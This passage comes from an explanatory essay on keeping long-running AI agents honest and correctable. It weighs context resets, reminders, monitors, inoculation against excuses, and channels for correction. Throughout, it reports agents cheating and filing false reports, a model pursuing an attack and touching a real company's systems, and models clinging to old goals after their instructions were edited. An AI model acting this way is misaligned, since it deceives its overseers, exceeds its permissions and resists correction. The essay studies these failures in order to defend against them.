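Any operator can replace the agent's context. This removes the agent's own bad examples, but also what it has learned about the job.

Compressing the context is a poor substitute. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far models drifted from an assistant's usual cautious, impersonal tone in 57 real coding sessions that included 169 compressions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average change after a compression was only 0.03 points, so compression neither restored the tone nor made the drift worse. The study measured tone rather than values, and the AI judges disagreed about how much drift there was, but the results do show that a shorter record can preserve a pattern.

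A full history from another agent carries a similar risk, because some models continue an earlier agent's drift. In Vaid's experiments, a fresh agent that received only notes cheated much less than one that kept the old conversation. The best compromise for the records agent is probably to start a fresh copy each day and give it the original instructions, a list of unfinished batches and the actual results of the checks, but not the previous agent's explanations of why certain failures didn't matter. The operator would have to take the results directly from the database, since a dishonest agent could repeat its false reports in its notes.

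### Reminders, company and permission to stop

Restating the instructions is easier than a fresh start. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating a character's full description at fixed intervals reduced drift, and that timing the reminders according to the model's behaviour was no better overall. Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's usual tone with a single exchange of about 78 tokens, and saw no sign that the effect faded over the periods they tested. But the reminder in Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5 lost much of its effect after one turn, possibly because Mythos 5 was still trying to finish an attack, while nothing in Ding and colleagues' test gave the model a reason to return to its earlier tone.

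A reminder is therefore most useful immediately before a decision that matters, such as writing the evening report. Repeating even a 78-token reminder at each of 1,000 steps would add 78,000 tokens to the context. Agents tend to keep up required actions better than prohibitions, so an operator could word the reminder as a requirement that every report include a line listing any failed checks, or "none". Each honest report would then give the agent an example to follow in the next one.

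Crews in isolated places also rely on routine, along with careful selection and contact with the outside world. Polar stations use all of these together, so we can't learn from their record how much each one helps. Selection may work better for models than for people, because a developer can test copies in the actual setting first. Size is a poor basis for choosing a model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistent models' moral answers were while they played characters. Model family accounted for about 96% of the variation in consistency, and larger models weren't systematically more consistent.

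A person can give an agent corrections that its own text can't. In Anthropic's replays, a direct note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from interacting with a real company's systems. But some kinds of contact do harm. Lu and colleagues' models drifted most in emotional conversations and discussions of their own nature, so the people in contact with an agent should mostly ask about the work and check the answers.

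People can't read everything that 1,000 agents write, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run, can pause it and alerts the user. When the company replayed situations that had gone wrong before, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. Monitoring also causes interruptions. If a monitor reviews 1,000 honest agents once a day and wrongly flags 2% of runs, the rate Khursheed and colleagues allowed for their monitor, someone will have to deal with about 20 false alarms a day.

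An operator can also have a different model check the work, since different models are less likely to share faults than copies of the same model. The checker should examine the batches before it reads the first agent's report, because the report may bias its judgment. Mixed teams take more work to test, and a weaker model can pass its habits on to a stronger one.

Finally, an agent needs an acceptable way to give up, like the penalty-free exit that a model took every time in Anthropic's replays. But an agent with this option may abandon work that is merely difficult. Asking it to report what it tried and why it stopped would let a person decide whether it should try again.

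### Practice against weak arguments

People can prepare for persuasion by practising on weak versions of the arguments they will face. Psychologists call this refutational inoculation, after vaccines. McGuire tested it on 168 students in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, using beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Some students read two arguments against a belief with detailed rebuttals. Others read arguments for it, or both kinds of text. The students then read a strong attack on the belief, which used either the arguments they had already seen rebutted or new ones.

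Students who read nothing about a belief rated their agreement with it at 12.44 out of 15, on average. The table gives the ratings after an attack.

| What students read before the attack | Attack with rebutted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

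Rebuttals protected the belief almost completely against the same arguments but not at all against new ones. However, McGuire cites earlier studies in which they gave some protection against new arguments too. Rebuttals and supporting arguments together worked better against new attacks. McGuire thought people don't bother to use arguments for a belief until they realise it is vulnerable.

When no attack followed, supporting arguments alone raised agreement more than any other preparation, to 13.48, but they gave little protection against attacks. Similarly, a model might endorse honesty more strongly after training without getting better at resisting a good excuse for a false report.

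In his 1976 thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, Philip Tetlock reports that 100 people took part in two experiments on beliefs of the same unquestioned kind. One experiment varied how much they were distracted, and the other varied how long they spent in sensory deprivation (none, one hour or 23 hours). Half of the conditions in each experiment included inoculation. Inoculated people accepted less of the attack, kept more of their original belief and thought of more counterarguments. Distraction and deprivation had no effect on any of the measures.

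This result supports inoculation, but it doesn't show that inoculation protects people from the effects of deprivation, because the experiment found no such effect. Tetlock suggested that deprivation normally makes people easier to persuade by disrupting their counterarguments, and people have few counterarguments ready for a belief they have never had to defend. He recommended repeating the experiment with a more debatable belief. The groups were also small. If he divided people evenly, the deprivation experiment had only about eight in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

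The equivalent for a model would be training on weak excuses for misconduct together with answers to them. The records agent might practise answering "this check often raises false alarms" and "the customer will never notice". It should also practise answering excuses that models have invented, such as those Khursheed and colleagues recorded. McGuire's results suggest adding positive reasons for honest reports, since nobody can list every excuse in advance. The agent may learn the excuse instead of the answer. Many of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, so the practice material should rebut bad arguments without including a complete false report that the agent could imitate.

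### Stable values can be wrong

All these measures help only if the values are worth keeping. An agent that never drifts would pursue a bad goal just as steadily as a good one. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. They add that today's agents are less dangerous partly because they can't sustain a deceptive plan for long. Similarly, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* notes that repeating a character's description also preserves its errors.

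This objection is serious because developers do get values wrong. Suppose training taught the records agent that honesty means disclosing everything it knows. It might put customers' private details in its reports and treat every instruction to stop as an attempt to make it hide something. Stronger protections on the agent's values would make this mistake harder to fix.

One reply is to make openness to correction one of the protected values. The most effective instructions Kutasov and colleagues used to write their training examples described an assistant that objects openly to rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to people. Jagadeesh and colleagues included openness to correction among their model's traits. The model resisted attempts to steer it towards harm better than the ordinary model did, but people could still steer it towards good behaviour. However, a model that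 accepts only good corrections must judge which ones are good, and if its values are wrong, it may reject the correction it needs.

Another reply is that an agent could resist a stranger's email, a colleague's bad example and its own earlier lapses, but accept a change from the operator through a channel that nobody else can use. This seems the most promising answer, since most of the dangers in long tasks come from the context rather than from the people responsible for the agent. It isn't easy to achieve, though. In Menon and colleagues' tests, some models kept pursuing an old goal after the researchers had edited their original instructions. An operator could also misuse the channel, so the agent should still refuse some orders.

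Developers can also fall back on retraining. Khursheed and colleagues found that a hundred or so steps of training were enough to overcome rules that a model had just learned. That result was worrying before, but it is reassuring when a developer needs to correct a bad value. The models rationalised as they changed, though, so the developer should check how the model reasons as well as what it does.

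The disagreement is partly about whether to trust a model's judgement more than its overseers' judgement. The goal of Claude's constitution is a good, wise and virtuous agent. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared models trained on constitutions for a virtuous agent, a subordinate one and a generic helpful one. As long as nobody can reliably verify a model's values, it makes sense to give more weight to correction by overseers, even if a good model will sometimes have to accept a worse decision. A developer should then measure how often an agent gives in to pressure from its context and how often it accepts a legitimate change to its instructions.

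The table matches each kind of failure with the measure most likely to help.

| Failure | Measure most likely to help | Sign that it has not helped |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges an unfamiliar situation | Training with reasons and varied examples | Good conduct in familiar tests only |
| Has learned to cheat from its rewards | Correcting the rewards and retraining | It keeps finding exceptions to rules it can recite |
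| Stops following instructions late in a run | Practice on long runs, and reminders before key decisions | Lapses return soon after each reminder |
| Slips out of the assistant character | Activation capping | A normal tone, but continued harmful acts |
| Copies earlier lapses | A clean context with independently checked facts | A fresh copy repeats the lapse |
| Accepts a bad argument | Rebuttals together with positive reasons | It resists the practised argument but not a new one |
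| Won't give up on an impossible task | A way to stop and a person to ask | It looks for a way round the restriction instead |
| Holds a wrong value steadily | A tested channel for legitimate correction | It agrees to change but acts as before |
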